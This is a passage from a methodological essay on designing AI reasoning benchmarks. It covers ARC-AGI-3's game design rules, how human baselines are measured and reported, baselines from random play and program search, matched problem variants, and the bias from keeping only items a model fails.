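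Using a published game saves the work of inventing one, but the same problem is more obvious. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has models play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* and scores them on 21 possible objectives, with average and top human scores for comparison. This may be a good test of planning over a long game, but it is weaker evidence about learning from scratch, because a model may have read the rules and players' advice.

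### The design rules of ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 don't explain their rules, to test whether a player can explore, settle on a goal and plan how to reach it. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By November, ARC Prize listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, just behind GPT-6.2. The games still separate the best models from smaller ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scores 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3.

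The rules for making the games are still useful to other designers. The foundation set up a small game studio, and *ARC-AGI-3* explains what its developers had to do. They could rely only on core knowledge, which they divided into four parts:

- Objects hold together and persist, and they can move, collide or hide one another.
- Basic geometry covers symmetry, rotation, holes, connections, and the difference between inside and outside.
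- Basic physics covers everyday expectations about gravity, momentum and bouncing.
- Some objects are agents, which act on purpose and pursue goals.

The games can't use language or cultural symbols, so a game can't contain letters, numbers or a recognisable picture of a key, and green can't mean "go". Players see a code such as vc33 instead of the developers' informal name for the game, which might give away the goal. The games are also turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

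Each game has at least six levels, although the paper's scoring examples assume five. The first is a tutorial that shows the player what the controls do, and it is easy enough that random play sometimes completes it. Later levels should get harder by making the player combine ideas from earlier ones. The foundation considers it a design mistake for a game to have only one idea and ever larger mazes.

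In level 1 of an invented game, an arrow key moves a small square, and the level ends when the square reaches a ring. In level 2, the square starts blue and the ring is red, and touching the ring does nothing until the square has crossed a striped tile that turns it red. Level 3 adds a block the player can push. In level 4, a second square chases the player, and the only way past is to push the block into its path. By level 6, the player must trap the chaser, change colour twice and reach the ring in the right order. Each idea is easy, and the early levels teach them one at a time, but a player who missed what the striped tile does will be stuck by the end.

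This structure makes failures easier to interpret. If a model finishes level 1 but not level 2, the controls and the input format are unlikely to be the problem. If it finishes the levels that introduce each idea but fails the one that combines them, the problem is probably combining them. A failure on a late level might also come from losing track over a longer game, since level 6 of vc33 takes about 50 moves and level 1 takes fewer than five.

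New games must also differ from existing video games and from each other. The foundation considers two games too alike if a single program can solve both and is at most half the combined length of the programs that solve each one separately.

Suppose one game has a 400-line solution and another has a 600-line solution, 1,000 lines in total. If someone writes a program of 500 lines or fewer that solves both, the pair fails and the studio has to change or drop one of the games. If the shortest program anyone can write for both has 700 lines, the pair passes.

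This check is more lenient than it looks. A 500-line program that solves both games also solves the second, so the 600-line solution to the second game was longer than it needed to be. If 600 lines is the minimum for the second game, no program for both can be shorter, and the pair can't fail, even if the 600-line program also solves the first game unchanged. With the shortest possible solutions, the check can only reject two games whose solutions are equally long. It still has some practical value because programmers rarely write the shortest possible program, and one well-organised solver may be shorter than two hasty ones.

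A designer who wants a stricter rule could compare the number of lines saved with the length of the shorter solution. For instance, the pair could fail if a joint program saves at least half of the shorter solution's 400 lines, meaning that it has 800 lines or fewer. The 700-line program would then count against the pair. The designer could also compare a candidate with well-known games in this way. The two-counter game would fail this comparison, because a program for the match game needs only a few extra lines to convert squares into matches.

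### Scoring three candidates

The table applies the checklist to three of the tasks above: the computer-drawn tangle of eight lines, the letter string with a single example, and the two-counter game.

| Feature | Tangle of eight lines | Altered-alphabet analogy | Two-counter game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained in a minute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No expert knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer easy to check | Yes | Partly, as PAP is defensible | Yes |
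| Several dependent steps | Yes, one at each crossing | Partly, only two or three | Yes |
| Chance of a lucky guess | 1 in 40,320 | About 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |
| No close match in print | Partly, as the format is old | Partly, as the format is old | No |
| Endless fresh versions | Yes | Yes, about 63 billion alphabets | No, one formula solves them all |

The two-counter game fails as a test because guessing at random gets it right half the time. Longer rows don't help, since the multiple-of-three method solves every length.

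The analogy puzzle is worth keeping but needs work. A second example would make the rule unambiguous. A designer could set three puzzles in a row and require all three answers to be right, which cuts the chance of passing by guessing to 1 in 512. The designer could also make the puzzles depend on each other by having each answer determine how the alphabet changes for the next one.

The tangle does best on the checklist, but it mainly tests perception, so it would be a bad choice for testing a claim about reasoning. The checklist doesn't cover whether a task fits the claim. Qwen's results also suggest that current models with programming tools may already solve such tangles.

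A task can also do well on most of the list without being easy. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay about models from early 2025 and before, describes a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three gaps on a three-by-three board. The models had to find the fewest moves from one arrangement to another. Several moved pieces diagonally, which the rules forbid, and GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum when a solver program needed 15. But few people would find the 15-move solution in a couple of minutes either. The board has only 60,480 arrangements, so a simple search program finds the answer almost at once. When Claude was first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, it went on to write that program and got the right answer.

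### What tasks without language or culture leave out

Removing language and culture makes a test fairer to people from different backgrounds and reduces the advantage a model gets from reading. It also removes much of what people reason about in ordinary life, such as what a vague request means, whether an excuse is believable, or why a friend has gone quiet. An ARC-AGI-3 game can include an agent that chases the player, but not one that regrets a promise. A model could therefore do perfectly on such games and be poor at everyday reasoning, and a person could be good at everyday reasoning and do poorly on the games.

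The foundation tries to avoid resemblances to existing games, but it can't remove the conventions that games share. Someone who has played video games knows that a level has a goal, that touching things is a good way to learn what they do, and that a shrinking bar is probably a bad sign. Part of what looks like human reasoning from core knowledge may therefore come from cultural experience, which models can also pick up from text.

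Some failures appear only in tasks full of ordinary detail. In one story from the essay with the sliding puzzle, a character left her jacket in a closet with an item in the pocket, and Claude later had her touch the item as if she were wearing the jacket. In another, Claude suggested that two federal agents pose as health inspectors to get into a hospital, although they had the authority to walk in. When questioned about this, Claude immediately saw the problem.

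That last detail makes these failures hard to turn into test items. A question with a checkable answer, such as "where is the item now?", draws the model's attention to what it overlooked. A better test might have the model write a long story in which a character leaves a coat behind, then have readers count how often she later holds something that was in its pockets. People would have to write stories under the same instructions, because human authors make this mistake too.

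## Showing that ordinary people can do the tasks

Designers are poor judges of how easy their tasks are because they already know the answers. They need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions.

A human baseline can support three claims that people often confuse: that some people can do a task, that most people can, or that the average person gets a certain score. Suppose ten people each try ten puzzles, and exactly two people solve each puzzle. Then for each puzzle, some people can solve it but most can't, and the average score is 20%. Two people might have solved all ten puzzles and the other eight none, or each person might have solved two. A model that solved five puzzles would beat eight of the ten people in the first case and all ten in the second.

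How many people must be able to do a task depends on what the test is meant to show. By Greg Kamradt's definition, AGI hasn't arrived while people can still do something that AI can't, so a few human solvers are enough. But a tester who wants to argue that a model lacks ordinary human reasoning because it failed a task needs a task that most people pass. If four people in five fail a puzzle, a model that fails it has done no worse than a typical person.

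### Running a trial with people

The conditions of a trial can affect whether a model appears to beat people. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people on 960 questions about pictures. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Thirteen of 20 models beat people under the first conditions, and six under the second. Few designers report such details. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports introducing benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested.

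The people tested should come from the group the claim is about. BabyVision's human average comes from 16 people with at least a bachelor's degree, according to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software that helps models play visual games. Adults without a degree may do worse. Even an open invitation attracts some people more than others. When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, it reported that only 70% of the people who registered for its paid sessions turned up.

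Testing ten people per task is usually not enough to show that most people can do a task. If five of the ten succeed, the true rate in the wider group could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. If 15 out of 20 succeed, the plausible range is about 53% to 89%, which is just high enough to support the claim.

Pay affects how hard people try, and how it combines with the time limit matters as much as the amount. If people have 90 minutes, can skip freely and get $5 for each success, they earn most by abandoning hard tasks for easier ones. A designer can avoid this by giving everyone a fixed list of tasks, paying for the whole session and adding a bonus for each right answer. Time limits should be long enough that few people reach them, unless the test is about speed. AI GameStore, another benchmark made of games, gave its 106 online players two minutes per game, so its baseline partly measures how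 quickly people get started.

The human score also depends on how many tries people get. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks to 1,729 online workers and told them after each try whether they were right. On the evaluation set, the harder half, people solved 47.8% of tasks on the first try, 60.2% within two tries and 64.2% within three. A model that gets two tries should therefore be compared with the 60.2% figure.

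People have to understand the controls before they start, or the trial will partly measure how confusing the website is. LeGris and colleagues made everyone solve a practice task and pass a short quiz. Even so, about 9% of the wrong answers on evaluation tasks were copies of a grid already on the screen, which suggests that some people were confused or had stopped trying. Practice should teach the controls but not the kind of reasoning being tested. Each person should see a task only once, because a second attempt tests memory.

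Some people will quit before finishing, possibly because they find the tasks hard. Of the 946 people who received evaluation tasks from LeGris and colleagues, 242 didn't finish. The average was 64.2%, but it would have been 55.9% if all the missing tasks had been failures and 68.9% if they had all been successes. Publishing that range is better than ignoring the dropouts.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists what testers should report about the people who took the test: how many there were, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. The same list would suit easy tasks.

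### The ARC-AGI-3 study

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives a total of 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They attended 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco and received about $130, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game, during which they could restart the current level but not return to earlier ones. Once they had spent 20 minutes on a game, staff asked them to finish, and at 30 minutes they had to stop. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

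The foundation tried to give people and AI the same information. Both got the same short prompt and list of available actions, and neither was told this was an ARC test. The foundation didn't select people for any skill, but its sample was limited to those who could spend 90 minutes at a testing centre on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday. It also excluded a few sessions in which people rushed through the games, dropping hard ones to look for easy ones. The paper attributes this to a misunderstanding of the incentives, but these players may have understood that skipping hard games could earn them more $5 bonuses.

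ARC Prize published the results for the 25 public games. Its table adds up to 145 completed games in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players completed the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35. The game lp85 had 54 plays, far more than any other, and only 15 completions, but leaving it out raises the overall rate only to 45%.

In six of the 25 games, more than half of the players finished, and in another four, exactly half did. If an easy task is one that most untrained adults can do within minutes, only the first six clearly qualify. The others aren't necessarily beyond most people, because finishing a game means completing every level. On lf52, for example, four of 11 players completed all ten levels and another four completed nine. The table shows how far everyone got in the five games with exactly ten plays, which were somewhat easier than the rest. Players finished the game in 28 of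 those 50 plays, but they completed 243 of the 340 levels, or 71%. The private games are harder by design, so people probably finish fewer of them.

When ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark, it announced that "Humans score 100%" and that AI scored less than 1%. The foundation bases the human score on tests in which about ten untrained members of the public tried each game. At least two of them completed each game, and typically five or more did. In the public set, 16 of the 25 games had at least five solvers. This is good evidence that people can solve the games. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) add independent support in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*. They asked people recruited online to think aloud as they played, and collected 144 successful runs by 64 people, covering all 25 public games. They kept only successful runs, so their data can't show how often people fail.

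The human and AI "scores" measure different things. The human score is the share of games that at least one person in a group completed, while the AI score reflects how far one model got and how many moves it needed. LessWrong commenter momom2 complained that the paper doesn't analyse how average people do, and estimated from its charts that they would score between 40% and 80%. The completion rates roughly fit that range. People were still far ahead of AI in March 2026, but by less than the announcement implied.

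### Choosing the reference player

ARC Prize originally used the second-best first-time player as the reference player, whose moves set the standard on each level of ARC-AGI-3. It then noticed that on at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest route. The second-best player might have guessed right, and a model that guessed wrong would lose marks for bad luck. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median player, whose result depends less on one lucky run. This change and a looser cap on the score for each level together raised both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point.

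The median covers only people who completed the level. According to ARC Prize's scoring documentation, the third-place player sets the standard when four or five people complete a level. By the same rule, the second-place player sets it when only two or three do, so the switch made no difference for those levels. In five of the 25 public games, including bp35, only two or three people completed the last level.

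GPT-6 Astra's lead over the median player is also more impressive than it sounds, because ARC Prize excluded players who got stuck when it calculated the median. On the hardest levels, the typical player didn't finish.

momom2 raises a different problem, which the switch doesn't solve. The reference player may be close to the fewest possible moves on one game and far from it on another. A model could then get the same score on both games after playing one of them much better.

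### What the two-solver rule allows

A game could enter ARC-AGI-3 only if at least two of about ten testers completed it. This rule is good at excluding impossible games but not hard ones.

Suppose only one person in five can complete a game. The chance that all ten testers fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. The chance that exactly one succeeds is about 27%. In the remaining 62% of cases, at least two succeed and the game gets in. The same calculation gives these results for other games:

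| Share of people who can complete the game | Chance that at least two of ten testers complete it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 99% |

Retesting makes the rule more lenient. The foundation sent failed games back to their developers, who revised them for another trial. A game that only a tenth of people can complete would have about a 60% chance of passing at least one of three trials with new testers, if the revisions didn't make it easier. But developers watched replays to see where people got stuck, so many of the revised games probably did become easier.

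Test designers also shouldn't use the same results both to choose tasks and to report how well people do on them. A game that one person in ten can complete is chosen only when the people trying it happen to do unusually well. When it is chosen, an average of 23% of them will have completed it, more than twice the true rate. The 42% figure for the public games may therefore be slightly too high.

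The essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* makes a similar argument about the previous version, which had an even looser rule. Some ARC-AGI-2 tasks require two or more output grids, and ARC Prize accepted a task if two people each got at least one grid right within two tries. The essay points out that over 300 candidate tasks didn't have two solvers. If the designers produced that many overly hard tasks, a few more probably got in by luck.

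The rule was reasonable for ARC Prize's purpose, which was to show that people could solve every task. A designer who wants to claim that most people can do a task needs a stricter rule, such as requiring at least 15 of 20 new testers to succeed. A task that half of people can do would then pass about 2% of the time, while a task that 90% can do would pass 99% of the time. However, this rule would also reject about a fifth of the tasks that 80% of people can do.

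### Human scores on the earlier versions

Several human scores for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Tasks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 97% and 98% | ARC-AGI-1, private set | Scores of two individuals |
| 98.8% | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | Tasks that at least one of about ten online workers solved within three tries |
| 64.2% | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | Average success of those workers within three tries |
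| 100% | ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks that at least two people solved, at least in part |
| 75% | ARC-AGI-2 | Success rate with every task weighted equally |
| 66% | ARC-AGI-2 | Share of attempted output grids that people got right |
| 62% | All candidates for ARC-AGI-2 | Share of attempted output grids that people got right |
| 60% | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Average that the foundation gave at launch |

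*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's competition, states that the two people who scored 97% and 98% solved all 100 private tasks between them. The online workers did much worse on the public evaluation set, even though those tasks are generally thought to be easier than the private ones, so the difference probably comes from the people and their motivation. The workers got $10 for five tasks that took them nearly half an hour on average. A few of them may have been as good as the two testers.

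At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, the foundation listed a "human panel" at 98% on the first version and 100% on the second. These scores don't show that the second is easier, because the 98% was one person's score and the 100% was the combined result of hundreds of people. In the same table, the foundation gave averages of 64.2% and 60% and said that all scores allowed two tries. But the 64.2% allowed three, and the average with two was 60.2%. So the averages for the two versions were almost equal, although the ARC-AGI-2 testers were paid better and could earn $5 for each task they solved.

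The average human score on ARC-AGI-2 is reported as both 60% and 66%. Kamradt told Scientific American that the average person scored 66%, which the technical paper defines as the share of attempted output grids that people got right. The launch announcement gave 60% for the semi-private set, a group of unpublished tasks that the foundation uses to test commercial models. It gave no counts, and the last test session took place after the launch. The 66% is most likely higher because it also covers the public training tasks, many of which the foundation put there because most testers solved them easily. Neither figure is a typical person's score on the whole test, because the 407 participants each attempted only about 33 of the 1,848 grids, and those who worked faster count for more in the average.

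The essay about the ARC-AGI-2 baseline argues for a still lower figure of about 53%. It estimates from a chart that each semi-private task had about 4.8 solvers on average, then divides that by nine testers. It uses nine because ARC Prize wrote that about nine or ten people attempted each task. But the paper reports 13,405 attempts at 1,848 grids, or only 7.3 per grid. If that held for the semi-private set, 4.8 solvers would be about 66%. ARC Prize has since released its test data, so a researcher could settle the question by counting the attempts.

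The same essay considers whether people did badly because many tasks have several equally good answers, in which case even a perfect solver might average only about 50%. It also predicts that no system will ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2 has since scored higher, so ambiguous tasks can't explain most of the human failures, unless models have learned from similar puzzles which answers the designers prefer. Difficulty and lack of effort are more likely explanations.

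### The case for percentiles

In *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, Chapin Lenthall-Cleary and Cole Gaboriault say they think almost all human baselines leave out the information readers need most, which is how widely people's scores vary. Without it, a model that scores 20% better than the average person might be slightly above average or better than nearly everyone. They ask testers to report the full distribution of human scores and details of how they chose the participants. If that isn't practical, they say testers should at least report results for two people or groups at different levels of ability, and estimate where each falls in the wider population.

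Workers averaged 64.2% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, but a third solved every task they tried and a sixth solved none. If everyone had the same 64.2% chance on each of five random tasks, only 11% would solve all five and fewer than 1% would solve none. Some of the extra spread comes from people who left after one or two tasks, but much of it probably reflects differences in ability or effort. The average therefore describes few of the people who took the test.

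Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault also argue that the true average on ARC-AGI-2 could be anywhere from 0 to 66%, because people had a reason to skip tasks that looked hard, but this doesn't follow. The foundation counted any view of more than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who gave up after ten seconds recorded a failure. Skipping could have lowered the average if people abandoned tasks they would have solved with more patience, or raised it if they rejected hard tasks within five seconds. Researchers might be able to tell from the released data which happened more often.

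LeGris and colleagues defend measuring whether anyone can solve a task at all, rather than how well people do on average. They point out that average scores depend on pay, time pressure and who signs up, so an average for online workers isn't a fixed measure of human ability. They expect solvability to be a more lasting measure. But it depends heavily on how many people try. Ten workers with three tries each have up to 30 chances at a task, while a model on the official ARC-AGI-1 test has two. A tester who credits people with every task that somebody solved should give models a similar number of chances, or compare them with individual people.

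ARC Prize's trials don't give reliable percentiles because participants saw different tasks, so one person's higher score may just mean that their tasks were easier. A designer could give the same 20 tasks to 50 people, which would take each person about 45 minutes at the 2.3 minutes that people typically spent on an ARC-AGI-2 grid. If the designer published a table with a row for each person and a column for each task, readers could work out how many people solved each task, the average score, and how many people a given model beat.

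## Ruling out answers reached without the intended reasoning

A trial with people can show that a task is easy for them, but a machine may get the right answer without reasoning as a person would, by guessing, trying millions of possibilities or remembering a similar problem. The simplest way to check for these shortcuts is to give the test to programs that plainly can't reason and see how well they do.

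### Guessing and random play

A designer should first check how well a simple strategy that ignores the task would score. In one part of *PotARCin*, which tests whether models can reuse the rule behind an ARC puzzle, the model sees five pairs of grids and has to say which ones follow the rule. It passes only if it judges all five correctly. Tossing a coin for each pair would work about 3% of the time. But around 71% of the pairs break the rule, so a program that always answers "invalid" passes 16% of the time on a set of newly written puzzles. On the same puzzles, MiniMax M2.5 passed 14% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 19%. Those scores are hardly evidence that either model understood the rules, even though they are well above what coin tossing would achieve. If each pair had an even chance of being valid, always giving the same answer would work no better than tossing a coin.

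Games have a different weakness, because a player who presses keys at random for long enough may stumble on the solution. ARC Prize released three preview games for ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025 and ran a competition for programs that could play them, with three more games kept hidden for scoring. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) admitted that some of the games were "too friendly to random search". Here are five of the entries:

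| Program | Approach | Levels completed | Moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small neural network that learns which moves change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of the screens seen so far, minus useless moves | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of the screens seen so far | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a set of ready-made operations | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
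| Tomas Engine | Language model | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

The score compares the number of moves a program makes with the number people make, which is why Tomas Engine scored slightly higher by completing one level than Explore It Till You Solve It did by completing 12. The full benchmark penalizes extra moves more heavily because it squares the ratio of human moves to program moves. If a person needs 10 moves for a level and a program needs 100, the program gets 1% for that level instead of 10%.

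ARC Prize also began screening the games themselves. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a program first played at random for up to 50,000 moves, to check that it couldn't win any level by accident. In a longer run of 1,000,000 moves, every level after the tutorial had to remain unbeaten. Developers also mapped the positions a player could reach in a level to calculate or estimate the chance that random play would win. They allowed at most one win in 10,000 attempts.

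The map for the first level of the game ls20 gives a 1 in 355 chance of winning by luck, far above the limit. The foundation tolerates some lucky wins on tutorial levels, which count least towards the score. In a game with six levels, the first is worth 1/21 of the total.

A test of a million random moves can miss a level that random play sometimes wins. If each attempt lasts 100 moves, the test covers only 10,000 attempts, and a level that random play wins once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of never being won. So it is worth also calculating the probability of a random win, at least for levels small enough to map.

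Random play is also a weak test of whether a game requires reasoning, because the best preview entries explored much more cleverly while hardly reasoning about the games. On one game, StochasticGoose made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned which parts of the screen responded. Designers should therefore test every new game with programs like StochasticGoose as well as with random play.

### Program search

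Program search is the equivalent of random play on grid puzzles, and it worked surprisingly well. In the first ARC contest, which drew 913 teams in 2020, the winning entry solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force. Most successful entries over the next three years took a similar approach.

The method starts with a library of simple hand-written operations, such as "flip the grid", "keep the largest object" or "fill closed shapes with yellow". The computer strings them together in every possible order and runs each resulting program on the example inputs. If a program gets every example right, the computer runs it on the test input and submits the result. This method beat language models for a while. On ConceptARC, a set of deliberately simple ARC-style tasks, the 2020 winner scored 52% and GPT-4 scored 25%, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning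 Tasks* (2023).

The obvious defence against brute-force search is to use rules with more steps. A library of 100 operations allows a million three-step programs. A computer that could check all of them in 30 seconds would need 50 minutes for the four-step programs and about three and a half days for the five-step ones. ARC-AGI-2 often combines several rules in one task, and it also excludes puzzles that brute force could solve.

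Search has improved since then. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presented AlexNot, a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks. AlexNot keeps a population of candidate programs and changes them a little at a time instead of trying every combination. It favours short programs that reproduce the examples accurately, and uses hand-written detectors for things like symmetry to choose what to try next. Each task takes about 30 seconds of processor time and costs $0.000035.

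Case and Danger compare this score with the top three in the 2025 contest, which were on private tasks. The comparison favors AlexNot, since anyone can study the public tasks while building a solver. But they also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24%. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's hidden tasks. Even if the two scores come from different sets of tasks, AlexNot seems to have solved some puzzles that NVARC couldn't.

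It is debatable whether any of this counts as a shortcut, since it would be strange to call every use of search cheating. Case and Danger argue that problem-solving is search, in people as well as machines. Rafael Harth's method for the seven-card puzzle, in which you change one letter at a time until every condition holds, is also a search. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the main theme of the 2025 contest as the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves a program for a single task.

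The answer depends on what is being claimed and on where AlexNot's building blocks came from. When AlexNot solves a task, it has found an explicit rule that a person can read and that works on a grid it hadn't seen. This rules out luck and meets Millière and Rathkopf's standard of a method that generalises, at least within the task. But people who knew what ARC puzzles look like chose its operations and detectors. In Chollet's terms, the program started with many priors, so its score is poor evidence that it can learn efficiently.

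AlexNot is most useful to a test designer as a baseline. If a program that can do little besides grid puzzles gets 13% for a fraction of a cent per task, a model's first 13 points are weak evidence of general reasoning. GPT-6.2's 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 is far above that baseline. The designer can publish the search program's score next to the models' scores, or drop the tasks it solves.

### Matched variants

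A model might also recall a similar problem or respond to a familiar phrase without working anything out. The standard check is a matched variant, a version of the task with the same structure and difficulty but different surface details. A solver that understands the task should do about equally well on every version.

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) built variants of this question: "Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have?" The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. Changing the numbers doesn't change the reasoning, since the answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters.

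The researchers wrote four versions of the problem with different small numbers and gave each one to the models at least 30 times. GPT-4 almost always got one version right and almost always got another wrong, which its 48% average doesn't show. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, while most other models stayed below 40% and many never gave a right answer. In the weaker models, some right answers came from mistakes that happened to cancel out, and the researchers corrected for these by hand.

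The models might have failed because they couldn't do the arithmetic or follow the family relationships. To check, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence and asked easier questions:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? This tests whether the model understands the family.
- How many siblings does Alice have? This adds a sum.
- How many girls are there in total? The answer is the same as in the original, but the solver doesn't have to see the family from the brother's side.

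Models that had scored close to zero on the original did well on all three, and the big differences between versions mostly disappeared. Every test that uses variants should include controls like these, because they narrow down what went wrong.

Reasoning models did better but were still erratic. The researchers tested them on a newer version of the problem, about friends instead of siblings, to reduce the chance that the models had seen it. DeepSeek's R1 got 59% right, although it scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A smaller model trained on R1's output scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much more consistent across versions of the problem. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

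The study also gives an example of how recall can pass for reasoning. The Alice problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, solved nearly all versions of it, including one in which Bob replaced Alice, but did badly on an unpublished problem that featured both of them. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on examples of the original problem. The model went from solving almost none of the original and Bob versions to solving almost all of them, but still did badly on the problem with both characters. So training on a leaked problem can produce the pattern seen in Claude. This doesn't show that Claude had seen the problem, since a month left little time for it to enter the training data, and the two-character problem may be harder.

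### Making sure the variants match

GSM-Symbolic (2024) is the best-known test of this kind, and it shows how easily variants can differ in difficulty. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

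*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test with 20 of the models. Only eight showed a change larger than chance could easily explain. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the old ones, although Mirzadeh's group had said that the range of numbers didn't increase significantly. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect for about half of the eight. For some of the others, the effect disappeared when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt. Only two models seemed to be relying purely on patterns they had learned.

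A designer can avoid both problems. Variants should have numbers of the same size as the original, and people should take about as long on them and make about as many mistakes. The test should also include many original questions. A model that gets 80% of such questions right in the long run could easily score from 72% to 88% on a random hundred, so a drop of three points on a test that size means very little.

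Newer models handle changed names and numbers fairly well. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9 percentage points on GSM-Symbolic, GPT-5 lost 1.3, o3 lost 2.2 and GPT-5.1 lost 5.2. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems. The stronger models largely handled new formats and wording, and only GPT-4o-mini did drastically worse when the problems included distracting information. Even with names and numbers changed, school mathematics is probably too easy to reveal much about the best models of late 2026.

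A designer of grid puzzles can keep the rule and change the grid. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks and gave models ten test grids for each rule, whereas most ARC tasks have only a few. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%.

Slips could explain part of this, because one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. But a model that had the right rule for every task and made a slip on one grid in 20 would still get all ten grids right in about 60% of tasks. It's more likely that Qwen often had a rule that was only partly right. A test with one grid per task would have given it full credit whenever that rule happened to produce the right grid.

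Changing a task's format can also show that a model is relying on recall. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the arbitrary digits that stand for colours in ARC grids with symbols such as ! and &. GPT-5.2's score fell from about 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that the model had got used to the digits by training on ARC puzzles. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read, so I wouldn't attribute the whole drop to training.

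### The trap of keeping only failed items

Designers who want tasks that are hard for AI often run a model on many items and keep the ones it gets wrong. This exaggerates how badly the model does, because it got some of those items wrong by chance.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 500 items correctly and a 50% chance on each of another 500. On a single run, it fails about 25 items in the first group and 250 in the second. The designer keeps only these 275 items and can report that the model scores 0% on them. If the same model takes the new test again, it will get about 24 of the 25 right and 125 of the 250, for a total of 149 out of 275, or 54%. It will appear to have improved greatly even though it hasn't changed.

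Real models behave like this too. GPT-5.4 took the 400 tasks in *PotARCin* twice and fully passed 185 the first time and 188 the second, but it passed only 146 of them both times. If someone had built a test from the 215 tasks it failed in the first run, the model would have passed 42 of them, or about 20%, in the second.

Keeping only items that the model fails several times in a row works if the pool contains items it nearly always fails. The imaginary pool has no such items. Requiring five failures in a row would leave about 16 items, and the model would still get half of those right on the next try.

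The simplest solution is to discard the results used for choosing items, run the model again on the items that remain, and publish that score as the starting point. In the example, the designer would report 54%. It is even better to use the failures only to find a promising *type* of task, and then write new items of that type for the real test.

Designers can also use one group of models to choose items and then test a different group. Singh and colleagues rewrote the stories in mathematics problems while keeping the calculations the same, used three older models to filter out easy rewrites, and tested 14 other models. Using separate models prevents the most direct form of the trap, but the filter still makes the test harder. With a moderate filter, the average score was about 9% lower, in relative terms, on rewritten GSM-Symbolic problems than on the original problems, and about 14% lower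 on rewritten problems from GSM-Plus, another set of variants. When they removed every rewrite that all three older models had solved, the average drop on such rewritten variants grew to about 28%.

The 14 models were the same throughout, so that increase came from the filter. The 28% therefore doesn't measure how much of the models' ability was memory. A fair comparison would put the original questions through the same filter.

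### Asking for the rule

Even a careful designer will miss some shortcuts, so it helps to check afterwards how a model got its answers. Beger and colleagues gave models the 480 ConceptARC tasks and asked them to state the rule for each task as well as produce the grid. They compared the models' rules with rules that people had written in an earlier study. They then sorted the rules into those the designers intended, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples.

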